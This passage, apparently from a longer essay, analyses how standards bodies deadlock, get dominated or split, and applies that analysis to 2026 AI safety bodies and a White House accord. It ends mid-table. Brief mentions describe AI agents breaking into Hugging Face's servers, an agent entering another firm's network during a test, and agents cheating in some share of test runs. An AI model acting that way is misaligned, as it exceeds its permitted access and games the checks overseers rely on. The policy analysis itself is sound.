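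A majority could therefore depend on who turned up. The Cairns meeting had 229 eligible voters, but only 86 voted on the choice of proposal. Intel's side accused Motorola's of bringing in consultants to vote. Wineinger (2005) reports in *Monterey Meeting Minutes* that the chair, Bob Heile, gave block voting as a main reason for making ballots anonymous. In March 2005 members voted 90 to 41 to keep them anonymous. Two days later 56 of 131 supported a roll call, which was enough because the rules required only 25% support.

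At Cairns, the two sides spent hours discussing a compromise. Supporters of Motorola's proposal suggested putting both designs in one standard, perhaps with a common signal that would let the two kinds of device coordinate. Intel's side objected that this would raise cost and power consumption, and that manufacturers had already invested in their chips. In Simcoe's terms, ω was high because both sides were about to sell products, and γ was low because any technical compromise would have made the devices worse.

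On 17 January 2006 the committee voted 71 to 4, with 10 abstentions, to recommend ending the project (McInnis, 2006, *Waikoloa TG3a Interim Meeting Minutes*). The agreement index was 0.75 for that vote and 0.31 for the confirmation vote of March 2005, so the committee agreed far more on ending the project than on either design. Heile (2006), in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, told IEEE staff that the process had been "in total deadlock". One side had been willing to accept a joint proposal, but the other had refused and had enough votes to block. eWeek reported that Intel's side had by then also taken its design to another standards body.

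In an email to colleagues that January, *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*, Heile partly blamed the voting rule. The 75% requirement made it relatively easy to block an action, Heile wrote, and economic pressure on voters was difficult to prove. But the rule cannot be the whole explanation, because a minority that can block an action still needs a reason to do so. In the same week, another IEEE committee agreed unanimously on a compromise draft for faster Wi-Fi, according to Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006). A sister committee working on slower radio links put two optional designs into one standard and passed it by 158 votes to 19 and then by 96 to 2, according to the IEEE.

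A third committee discussed a way to discourage blocking. According to minutes published by the IEEE (2006), a member suggested that if a merged proposal failed to reach 75%, the committee should ask to have its own project withdrawn. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that such threats work, because nothing stops the members from starting again after the deadline.

### The suspension of 802.20

Neither side could win in the ultra-wideband committee, but critics of another IEEE committee, 802.20, which was writing a mobile broadband standard, complained that one company was winning too easily. In January 2006 an Intel engineer complained that at least 20 consultants were voting as a bloc for the chip company Qualcomm, according to IT World Canada. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* put Qualcomm's share of the votes at two-thirds to three-quarters. The committee's chair later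 disclosed that he was also a Qualcomm consultant.

Steve Mills, chair of the IEEE's standards board, had warned the committee on 5 May 2006 that disclosures of members' true affiliations were "materially incomplete", a warning he repeated in *Update on IEEE 802.20* (Mills, 2006). On 8 June the board suspended the committee until 1 October. The main reasons, according to Mills (2006) in *Status of 802.20*, were that the group had become unusually contentious, with three appeals pending, and that a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency and "possible 'dominance'".

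That September, the board announced a plan to appoint new officers and tighten the rules on disclosing affiliations, TMCnet reported. It also asked members without a conflict of interest to supervise the committee and watch for attempts to dominate it. The IEEE's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* defined such attempts to include deliberately blocking a standard as well as forcing one through. Under that definition, the side that refused to compromise on ultra-wideband might have had to justify its refusal.

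On 16 July 2007 the supervisors changed the committee's voting rule to one vote per entity (IEEE correspondence, 2008). Microwave Journal reported that the committee then accepted a draft and sent it to a ballot. The IEEE had approved the standard by mid-2008. The supervisors later voted 9 to 0 to restore individual voting (Gilb, *Ballot results, UC-EC motion to return 802.20 to normal operation*). The new rule may have helped, but the committee also had new officers and closer supervision, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

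One vote per firm prevents a company from winning by sending more people, and the Frontier Model Forum's board already has one seat per firm. The problem could return if a safety body admitted evaluators, universities and consultancies, since developers would pay some of them. Such a body would need to know who pays each voter, which the IEEE had trouble finding out.

### The vote on encrypted media

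In 2017, the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages and browsers, settled a dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions by outvoting the minority. The extensions give browsers a common way to play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that belonged to the consortium, wanted members to promise not to sue people who bypassed the protection for lawful purposes such as security research.

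In July the consortium's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the standard without that promise, and the Foundation appealed. The members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The consortium published the standard on 18 September 2017 and the Foundation resigned the same day.

About 65% of those who voted yes or no were in favour, so the standard would have failed under the IEEE's 75% rule. The consortium avoided a deadlock but lost a member. It could withstand the Foundation's departure because the main browsers already supported the system and videos continued to play. A safety body that outvoted a leading developer would be in a worse position, since it needs that developer to run the test.

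### What changes when the standard is a safety test

Customers enforce widely used compatibility standards, because a firm that ignores one makes products that do not work with anyone else's. Simcoe could therefore study delay without having to study cheating. A developer that skips a safety test faces no such penalty, because its model still works with other companies' software.

If a safety body agrees on a demanding test within weeks, that could mean its members agree about the danger or that they do not expect to have to comply. Firms fought for years over ultra-wideband because they expected the winning design to bind them. Simcoe suggests that when rivals negotiate codes of conduct or certification programmes, the conflict may appear in later compliance or in competing standards instead of in slow bargaining.

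Firms waiting for a compatibility standard lose sales, so most have a reason to settle. Members of a safety body, by contrast, can keep releasing models while they argue, and the added risk falls largely on the public, which has no vote. Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sponsors prefer either proposal to having no standard. A developer that prefers no standard can hold out indefinitely, and it may leave if a neutral member picks a test at random.

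When the ultra-wideband committee gave up, its two sides could let customers choose, since customers can tell whether a wireless device works. A failed safety standard has no good fallback, because customers can't tell whether a laboratory's virology test would have caught a dangerous model, at least until one causes harm.

In one respect, though, safety tests should be easier to agree on than radio designs. Building two radio designs into one device makes it more expensive and uses more power, but a developer can run two tests on the same model with some extra time and computing. If one firm favours a test for falsehoods and another a test for needless refusals, the body can adopt both. Requiring models to pass both would be stricter than either proposal, but letting each firm choose would be a serious mistake, because each would choose the test its models already pass. The sister committee's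 two optional designs were a reasonable compromise for radios, but the same solution could leave a safety standard with no real requirements.

Thresholds are even easier to trade. If one member wants to allow agents to cheat in 1% of runs and another in 5%, they can settle on 3%, even though nobody has shown that 3% is safe. In Simcoe's model, the best available proposal becomes the standard, and concessions change only who gains from it. But Simcoe warns that when concessions take the form of design by committee, a longer dispute need not produce a better standard. A midpoint between two thresholds is a concession of this kind.

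Even an orderly process may be too slow. If a safety test took the IETF's average of 774 days, developers would probably have already replaced the models it was written for. A body could shorten the work by having members agree on the threat and the required response while a neutral evaluator writes and updates the questions. No member would then gain from having written the test, although each would still care how its own models scored. Members would also have to accept a test they had not seen, which a developer with a launch approaching may be reluctant to do.

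## Staying out and founding a rival body

When the IEEE's ultra-wideband committee could not choose between two designs, Intel's side took its design to another standards body. Taking a proposal to whichever body is most likely to approve it is called forum shopping. A firm can also help found a new body, or stay out and rely on its own tests. AI developers did some of each in 2026, and research on other industries helps explain how they have grouped themselves.

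### Choosing a friendly body

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole (2006) explain in *A Model of Forum Shopping* why a sponsor that is free to choose a body usually doesn't pick the most lenient one. Approval is useful to the sponsor only if users believe it, and users ignore a body that approves nearly everything.

In their model, users know roughly how good a proposal is likely to be, but only the body that reviews it learns its actual value to them, v. In a simplified version, the body approves the proposal if

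v + απ ≥ 0

where π is the sponsor's profit if users adopt the proposal and α is the weight the body gives to that profit. A body with an α of 0 considers only the users.

Suppose v is equally likely to lie anywhere between −6 and 4, and π is 4. The average value of v is −1, so users will not adopt the proposal without an endorsement.

| Weight on the sponsor's profit (α) | Chance of approval | Average value to users if approved | Sponsor's expected profit |
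|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 90% | −0.5 | 0 (users ignore the approval) |

The sponsor chooses the body with an α of 1, the friendliest one whose approval users will still act on. Users then gain nothing on average. With the strictest body, they would have gained an average of 0.8 per proposal reviewed.

A weaker proposal needs a stricter body. If v lies between −8 and 2, users will trust only a body with an α of 0.5 or less, and the chance of approval falls to 40%. The sponsor can improve its chances with a concession such as cheaper licences. If it gives up 1 of its profit to make the proposal worth 1 more to users, the chance of credible approval rises to 60%, and its expected profit rises from 1.6 to 1.8.

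In *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007), Chiao, Lerner and Tirole compared the rules of existing bodies and found that those favouring sponsors tended to demand fewer concessions from them. This fits the model, in which sponsors of strong proposals go to bodies that favour them and make few concessions, though a correlation between rules doesn't show why any particular sponsor chose its body.

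For AI, the sponsor might be a developer that wants its system recognized as safe, and the users might be customers, insurers or a government deciding whether to regulate. But users in the model bear the consequences of a bad approval, so they have reason to reject a lenient body. A company that buys an AI system to draft contracts, by contrast, loses little if the same system could also help someone make a virus. The model also depends on users knowing how lenient each body is, which they could learn about a new AI body only by watching it for some years. A lenient body might therefore keep its credibility until a serious accident.

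### Choosing allies

A firm choosing between alliances also cares about who else belongs. Robert Axelrod and colleagues (1995) proposed a simple theory of this choice in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*. A firm wants its alliance to be large, because a widely supported standard is more likely to succeed, but it would rather not help its rivals, especially close ones. The value of an alliance to a firm is

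total size of its members − α × size of distant rivals − (α + β) × size of close rivals

Here α is the disincentive to ally with any rival, and β is the extra disincentive to ally with a close one. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, a distant rival of size 10 adds 5 to the value of the alliance and a close rival of the same size subtracts 5. The theory predicts that firms will settle into an arrangement in which no firm would gain by switching sides.

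Axelrod and colleagues tested it on UNIX, an operating system that computer makers sold in incompatible versions. In 1987 AT&T, which owned UNIX, agreed to develop the next version with Sun Microsystems. Seven competitors, including IBM, feared that Sun would gain an advantage, and in 1988 they founded the Open Software Foundation to develop their own version. AT&T, Sun and their allies responded by founding UNIX International.

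The test covered nine companies and treated two as close rivals if both specialised in technical workstations or both sold a general range of computers. Nine firms can divide between two alliances in 256 ways, counting the case where all join the same one. Under the theory, two of these divisions are stable, and one of them correctly placed every firm except IBM, which it put on AT&T's side.

About 8% of randomly chosen pairs of arrangements would include one at least as accurate, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The theory also could not predict which of its two stable arrangements would occur.

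The two UNIX camps began to cooperate in 1993, as Microsoft prepared to sell a rival operating system, and UNIX International merged into the Foundation the following year. The split had lasted about five years and helped neither side against Microsoft.

### The browser makers and HTML

Web browser makers left an established standards process and eventually prevailed. The World Wide Web Consortium had been responsible since the 1990s for the standard for HTML, the language of web pages. By 2004 the consortium wanted to replace HTML with a stricter language based on XML, a general format for structured documents. Browser makers objected that existing pages would not work with the new language and that website developers needed improvements to HTML sooner.

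In June 2004 Mozilla and Opera asked a consortium workshop to resume work on HTML. According to the current HTML standard's history section, the consortium's staff and members voted to continue with HTML's replacement instead. Within days, Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group, or WHATWG, to do the work themselves.

The consortium changed its mind in 2006, and from 2007 the two bodies worked together on HTML5. In 2011 they concluded that their goals differed. The consortium wanted to publish a finished version, while WHATWG wanted to update the standard continuously. HTML then had two standards for several years, with small but irritating differences between them.

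The World Wide Web Consortium and WHATWG settled their dispute in May 2019. Under their agreement, WHATWG maintains the only version of HTML, while the consortium comments on it and can endorse WHATWG's drafts as its own recommendations.

WHATWG won because its members wrote the browsers. The consortium could approve any language, but a web page cannot use a feature that browsers do not support. Frontier AI developers have a similar advantage over any body that does not include them, since only they can test an unreleased model or hold it back.

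But the split ended partly because two standards made extra work for everyone who built websites or browsers. Rival safety standards would create less pressure to merge. Auditors and customers might complain about dealing with both, but a developer that preferred the weaker standard would have little reason to want a merger.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers under government oversight and can impose penalties that a purely voluntary body cannot. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with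 its aim but had called in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

Amodei's September essay called for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries. Hassabis welcomed it and linked it to the July proposal. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a joint body before the essay appeared. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

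Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan had changed considerably since July.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The three companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Backing and oversight from Washington | None at first |
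| Testing | The body tests models itself, up to 30 days before release | The body supports outside testers and might also test models itself |
| Models covered | All frontier models, open or closed, from any country; start-ups and academic systems exempt | Those above a threshold still to be set; Meta and many open developers probably not in the first round |
| Enforcement | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US | Not yet specified |
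| Target date | Before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

The Authority would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define what developers' existing voluntary commitments require in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group disagreed about testing. Asianet Newsable reports that some members wanted the Authority to run its own tests because they thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing office, lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly.

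The working group had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, for chief executive. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing office and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not approached everyone on the list, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

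In Lerner and Tirole's terms, these names would help users guess α before the Authority has its own record. Krishnan and Prabhakar would reassure different political parties, and Barnes would bring experience in testing models. Christiano has that experience too, but outsiders judging whether the Authority was too friendly to its founders would want to know about his seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

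The Authority appears to have still been a plan in early December 2026. The firmest reports date from late September, when its founders had not settled its membership rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that they had not set out any enforcement powers either. The Authority therefore has no record of votes, tests or compliance from which to judge its members' cohesion.

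### Why the closest rivals joined forces

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest public models and are probably one another's closest competitors. Axelrod and colleagues' theory would therefore have predicted that each would look for partners elsewhere rather than join this alliance.

This is probably because a safety standard serves a different purpose from an operating system. A computer maker that shared a standard with its closest rival gave up an advantage over it, whereas a developer that delays a model for testing wants its closest rival to accept the same delay. For a safety standard, β could even be negative, which would make close rivals the most valuable members.

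Politics also pushed the founders towards a small group. Stan reports that the White House drafted an order to create a public–private body, but the draft did not win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government took any further part.

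That condition gave a large opponent a near-veto over a government-backed body, like the one a determined minority has in a standards committee. The founders avoided the veto by starting without the opponents, but gave up government authority, at least for now. They may have had a similar reason to work outside the Frontier Model Forum, where Meta has a seat on the board.

### The objections

The sharpest public objection came from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In a blog post on 13 September, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez did not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the disagreement was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

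Cohere's later conduct supports this account of its motives. In November it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, signatories agreed to allow some independent testing of their models and to follow common technical standards. A company that simply wanted to avoid safety rules would have had little reason to sign, though the call required little of Cohere in practice because it has no clear means of enforcement.

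The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would burden new companies more than established ones and could protect closed developers from open models, which may be their most serious long-term competitors. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is to receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years.

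"Cartel" is partly a metaphor here. An ordinary cartel restricts output to raise prices, whereas a testing standard could raise its members' own costs and still protect them from newcomers. An agreement to slow development is closer to a literal cartel, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that antitrust law could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

Meta and Nvidia opposed coordination itself. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) relays a report that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the new body. According to *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Meta holds that no private or public organisation should govern AI and that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Nvidia's Huang objected to the warnings behind the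 proposals, telling a conference in September that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science".

Elon Musk's public statements were friendlier. In July he called Hassabis's proposal "a good starting point for discussions," and in September he wrote that Amodei was right. But endorsing a framework doesn't commit a company to having its models tested under it, and Musk's company is not among the three founders named in the reports.

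Free-riding cannot fully explain Meta's opposition. A developer that only wanted to benefit from the others' precautions would have stayed out quietly, as in the six-firm game discussed earlier. Meta has a reason to object if it expects the rules to reach it later, as they could under both versions of the plan. Hassabis wanted the voluntary tests to become a legal requirement soon after they proved effective, and the September plan would let the Authority cover Meta's models once they passed its capability threshold.

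Meta and Nvidia may also sincerely believe that central rules are unnecessary or harmful. Their public arguments are as consistent with that belief as with commercial self-interest. CNA reports that both later signed a White House accord on safety controls alongside the Authority's three founders, so they do not refuse every joint commitment.

### The founders' reply

The founders' best answer to the cartel charge is the design Hassabis published in July. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would hold the rest. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. If the founders kept both provisions, the leading developers could not easily write the rules alone, and small companies would avoid the cost of testing.

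Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping public rules for private benefit. Amodei replies that the company has tried to put caution and prudence ahead of speed and profit, and also proposes that rules apply to every frontier developer in the United States, including Anthropic.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the same essay says that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to persuade a company to slow down, but it is also close to the critics' fear that the leaders will slow down together and stay ahead.

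The exemption could put start-ups at a disadvantage. Hassabis told Axios that being tested as a frontier developer would be a "prestige kind of asset". Exempt companies would not gain that prestige, and cautious customers might prefer a supplier with the Authority's approval. The Authority could reduce this disadvantage by letting exempt companies volunteer for the tests at a fee they could afford.

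Cohere's complaint about who writes the rules would remain even if the exemption worked perfectly. The July design partly addresses it, but as of September the companies had not decided who could join the Authority. Until they publish its rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the independent majority was kept after government oversight was lost.

Other critics want stronger regulation. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. A person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to public concern, without necessarily solving the problem. The three founders already belong to the Forum, so they will need to show what a second body can do that the first could not. Testing models, or approving the auditors who test them, would be a clear difference.

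### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia helped form, began work before the Standards Authority had a name. It launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members included Intel, Adobe, Cloudflare, Visa and BlackRock. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

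The Alliance's first proposal was the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment. SAFE would work as follows:

1. An organisation confidentially reports a security incident, an agent's misbehaviour or a near miss.
2. The Alliance analyses the report and notifies anyone the incident affected.
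3. It looks for failures of safety controls that recur among its members.
4. It makes recommendations based on the incidents rather than on vendors' advice.

Members also contributed software. Microsoft supplied a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, Okta supplied ways to verify an agent's identity, and Amazon supplied a language for writing rules about who may do what.

Most of this places little burden on a member. A bank can join without having to delay a product or meet a threshold, which probably helps explain how the Alliance grew from about two dozen founders to more than 120 members in about a week. Its membership also fits Axelrod and colleagues' theory fairly well, because a chip maker, a payment company and an asset manager can support the same project without helping close rivals. Some members do compete, such as Nvidia and Intel in chips and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks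 in security software, but sharing reports and free tools may give them little to fight over.

The absence of the three largest closed developers matters more for SAFE than how many members it has. Hugging Face can report what it saw when agents attacked its servers, but only OpenAI has the full training history of the models that attacked them. An exchange without the leading developers would therefore collect more information about the damage from such attacks than about their causes.

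### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, is meant to help outside assessors check whether an AI system meets existing standards. Many standards set a general aim, such as adequate human oversight, without specifying what evidence would prove that a product achieves it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will translate international standards and established frameworks into practical assessment criteria. These could differ for models, the infrastructure they run on and the applications built with them.

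Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant from one company, which uses a model from a second company on servers owned by a third. If there are no common criteria, the hospital may have to ask each company for separate evidence, and the next hospital may repeat the work. Common criteria could let an assessor check each part once and let other buyers reuse the results.

OpenAI presents Appia as part of an effort that also includes a stronger government testing office and a lasting US framework. OpenAI also supports the Standards Authority, but backing both is not obviously forum shopping. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would gain little from supporting outside assessment in one place and joint rules in another.

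### Competing bodies or different jobs?

The three organisations mostly plan to do different work.

| | Standards Authority (planned) | Open Secure AI Alliance | Appia Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Common rules for frontier developers | Open security tools and shared incident reports | Criteria for assessing AI systems |
| Incidents | Rules on what developers should report | A confidential channel for reports | – |
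| Outside assessment | Qualifications for auditors; perhaps its own tests | – | Specifications that assessors can use |
| Leading developers | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Microsoft and Amazon have contributed software | OpenAI supports it |

Appia and the Authority could complement each other. Appia would specify what an assessor should check, and the Authority would decide who is qualified to check it and which models need checking. They would compete only if the Authority wrote conflicting criteria.

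Incident reporting is a more likely source of conflict. Suppose a developer's agent enters another company's network during a test but does no damage. The Authority's rules might require a detailed account of the failure, while SAFE might accept a short confidential one. If either report counted as responsible disclosure, the developer would choose the less embarrassing one. The two bodies could prevent this by using the same form and sharing all reports with each other. California's deadlines for reporting critical incidents would still apply, but many near misses may fall outside them.

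Forum shopping could also occur inside the Authority. If it approves five audit firms and lets developers choose among them, each developer will be tempted to hire the firm most likely to pass its model. The strictest firms would then lose business, which would give the others a reason to be lenient. The Authority could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. Assigning and paying auditors this way would matter more than whether Appia or the Authority had written their checklist.

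For now, a company can belong to more than one body. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum and contribute to the Open Secure AI Alliance, so joining the Alliance was not a defection from the Forum. The organisations would become real rivals if the US government gave legal weight to only one body's approval. Nvidia and the Authority's founders would then have a strong reason to fight over which body received that power, and a developer that disliked the chosen body's rules could no longer avoid them by staying out.

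## Wide membership and weak terms

In September 2026, Meta and Nvidia objected to the idea of a joint standards body, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. Yet on 29 September all five companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Meta and Nvidia may have reconsidered, or the accord may have required so little that even opponents of common rules could sign it. Political scientists have faced the same puzzle with treaties that many states join and nearly all of those states obey.

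### What high compliance can hide

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states usually keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calls this group the managerial school. In its view, states break agreements mostly because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack the means to comply or because circumstances change. It therefore recommends settling disputes, giving technical and financial help and making states' conduct easier to see. Downs writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the spread of cooperation into areas such as security and human rights led many scholars to question the value of enforcement.

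Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but draw a different lesson from it:

1. States choose which agreements to make, and they seldom put great effort into negotiating one that they expect to break.
2. Most existing agreements therefore require only modest departures from what members would have done anyway.
3. A member gains little by breaking such an agreement, so nearly all comply even if nobody threatens to punish them.
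4. As an agreement becomes more demanding, the gain from breaking it grows faster than the gain from keeping it.
5. More demanding agreements therefore need stronger penalties, and the good record of undemanding ones is no evidence that they can do without.

They illustrate the problem with the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. The board member attends 15 concerts in the local district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so the board member decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the local orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, so comparing mistakes means little without knowing how difficult the music was.

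The depth of an agreement is how far it makes members act differently from how they would have acted without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the terms with members' behaviour at the time of signing, or with the trend before it. If developers were already adding a week to their safety tests every year, a promise to add another week next year would have some depth compared with their behaviour at signing, but none compared with the trend.

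To illustrate the fourth step, suppose two developers each delay every release by x weeks more than they would choose alone. Each loses x² from its own delay and gains 10x from its rival's. A developer loses very little from a short delay because its payoff barely changes near the timing it likes best.

| Extra delay | Each firm's gain if both comply | Further gain to a firm that cheats |
|---|---|---|
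| 1 week | 9 | 1 |
| 3 weeks | 21 | 9 |
| 5 weeks | 25 | 25 |

Going from one week to five less than triples the value of the agreement but multiplies the gain from cheating by 25. At one week, a cheat gains 1 and loses 9 for each later round its rival stops cooperating, so the prospect of a brief breakdown is enough to deter cheating. At five weeks, a cheat gains 25 and loses 25 for each such round, so it breaks even when cooperation stops for one round.

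Downs and colleagues describe two states that would set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. With an interest rate of 5% per period, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each state responds to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension supports a cut of no more than about 37%.

This argument assumes that members can gain by cheating, and Downs and colleagues restrict it to agreements that limit mutually harmful behaviour, such as high tariffs or arms increases. If AI developers are instead in a stag hunt, where no one gains by cheating while the others cooperate, a demanding agreement between them could survive without penalties.

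### Whether shallow agreements can deepen

An undemanding agreement may still be a useful start. Members that meet regularly learn which of them keep their promises, and a company that has already hired an auditor can expand the auditor's work more cheaply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, began by requiring rich countries to halve their use of certain chemicals, and within three years its members had agreed to phase them out. But the Protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so it doesn't show that agreements become stricter without enforcement.

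Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a later article that bodies are more likely to become deep if they start small. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven states that vote on a single pollution limit. The states are ranked from the one that wants the strictest limit to the one that wants the loosest. Under majority rule, the eleven states adopt the limit that the sixth prefers. If only the first five are members, they adopt the limit that the third prefers, which is stricter. The founders should therefore admit reluctant states only once they have become more willing.

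Gilligan objects that this result comes from assuming one limit for everybody. Members of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, accepted different targets. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes which others to invite and a separate limit for each, and every invited state has to accept. Leaving out a reluctant state then reduces the number of states that cooperate without tightening the limits on the rest. The founders of the world trade agreement of 1947 seem not to have debated breadth and depth. They invited states widely, and the agreement's 23 members made up about 60% of the world's market economies.

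The way a body sets its terms can make a large difference to the total delay its members accept. Suppose six developers are willing to delay a release by at most 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10 weeks. A common rule that all six will sign can require only one week, for a total of six weeks. If the founders leave out the three least willing developers, they can require six weeks, for a total of 18. If each developer instead commits to its own maximum, all six can join and the total is 30 weeks.

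However, separate terms suit developers less well than they suit the states in this model. The states want one another to pollute less, but none loses customers to a state with a looser limit. A developer that would wait ten weeks if its rivals did the same may refuse when its closest rival has promised only one week. Adding up the weeks that developers promise is also misleading if most of the danger comes from the least careful developer.

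Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement gives some states more incentive than they need, because some find it easier to comply than others. They add that tailored two-party deals require many more negotiations. Six developers would need 15 two-party deals to cover every pair. A safety body might do better to give everyone the same test and let members differ in how soon they must pass it or how much of the cost they pay.

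### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
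2. An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problem.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal and the external reviewers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But the accord itself includes no penalties. It also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). Of the four parts of an evaluation standard, it details only the first, the list of threats. The companies can still choose their own tests and thresholds, and "fixing" a problem could mean anything from a software patch to cancelling a release.

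Meta could sign partly because the accord leaves each company responsible for its own products, as Meta had wanted. People with opposite hopes for regulation could also welcome the accord. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later, which left Amodei some hope of regulation without committing Sacks to anything.

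According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the head of the chip maker AMD were at the White House that day but did not sign, despite the accord's weak terms. Microsoft signed a more demanding text in Paris six weeks later, so a general dislike of commitments is unlikely to explain its decision.

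Judging the accord's depth by Downs and colleagues' method requires knowing what the signatories were doing before it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them, as several did at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which already expects its members to support third-party evaluations. The accord may require a larger change from Nvidia and xAI, which are not members.

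Experts disagreed about whether this was enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger, a conclusion close to that of Downs and colleagues.

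### The December dates

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and they agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines, citing a White House statement.

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
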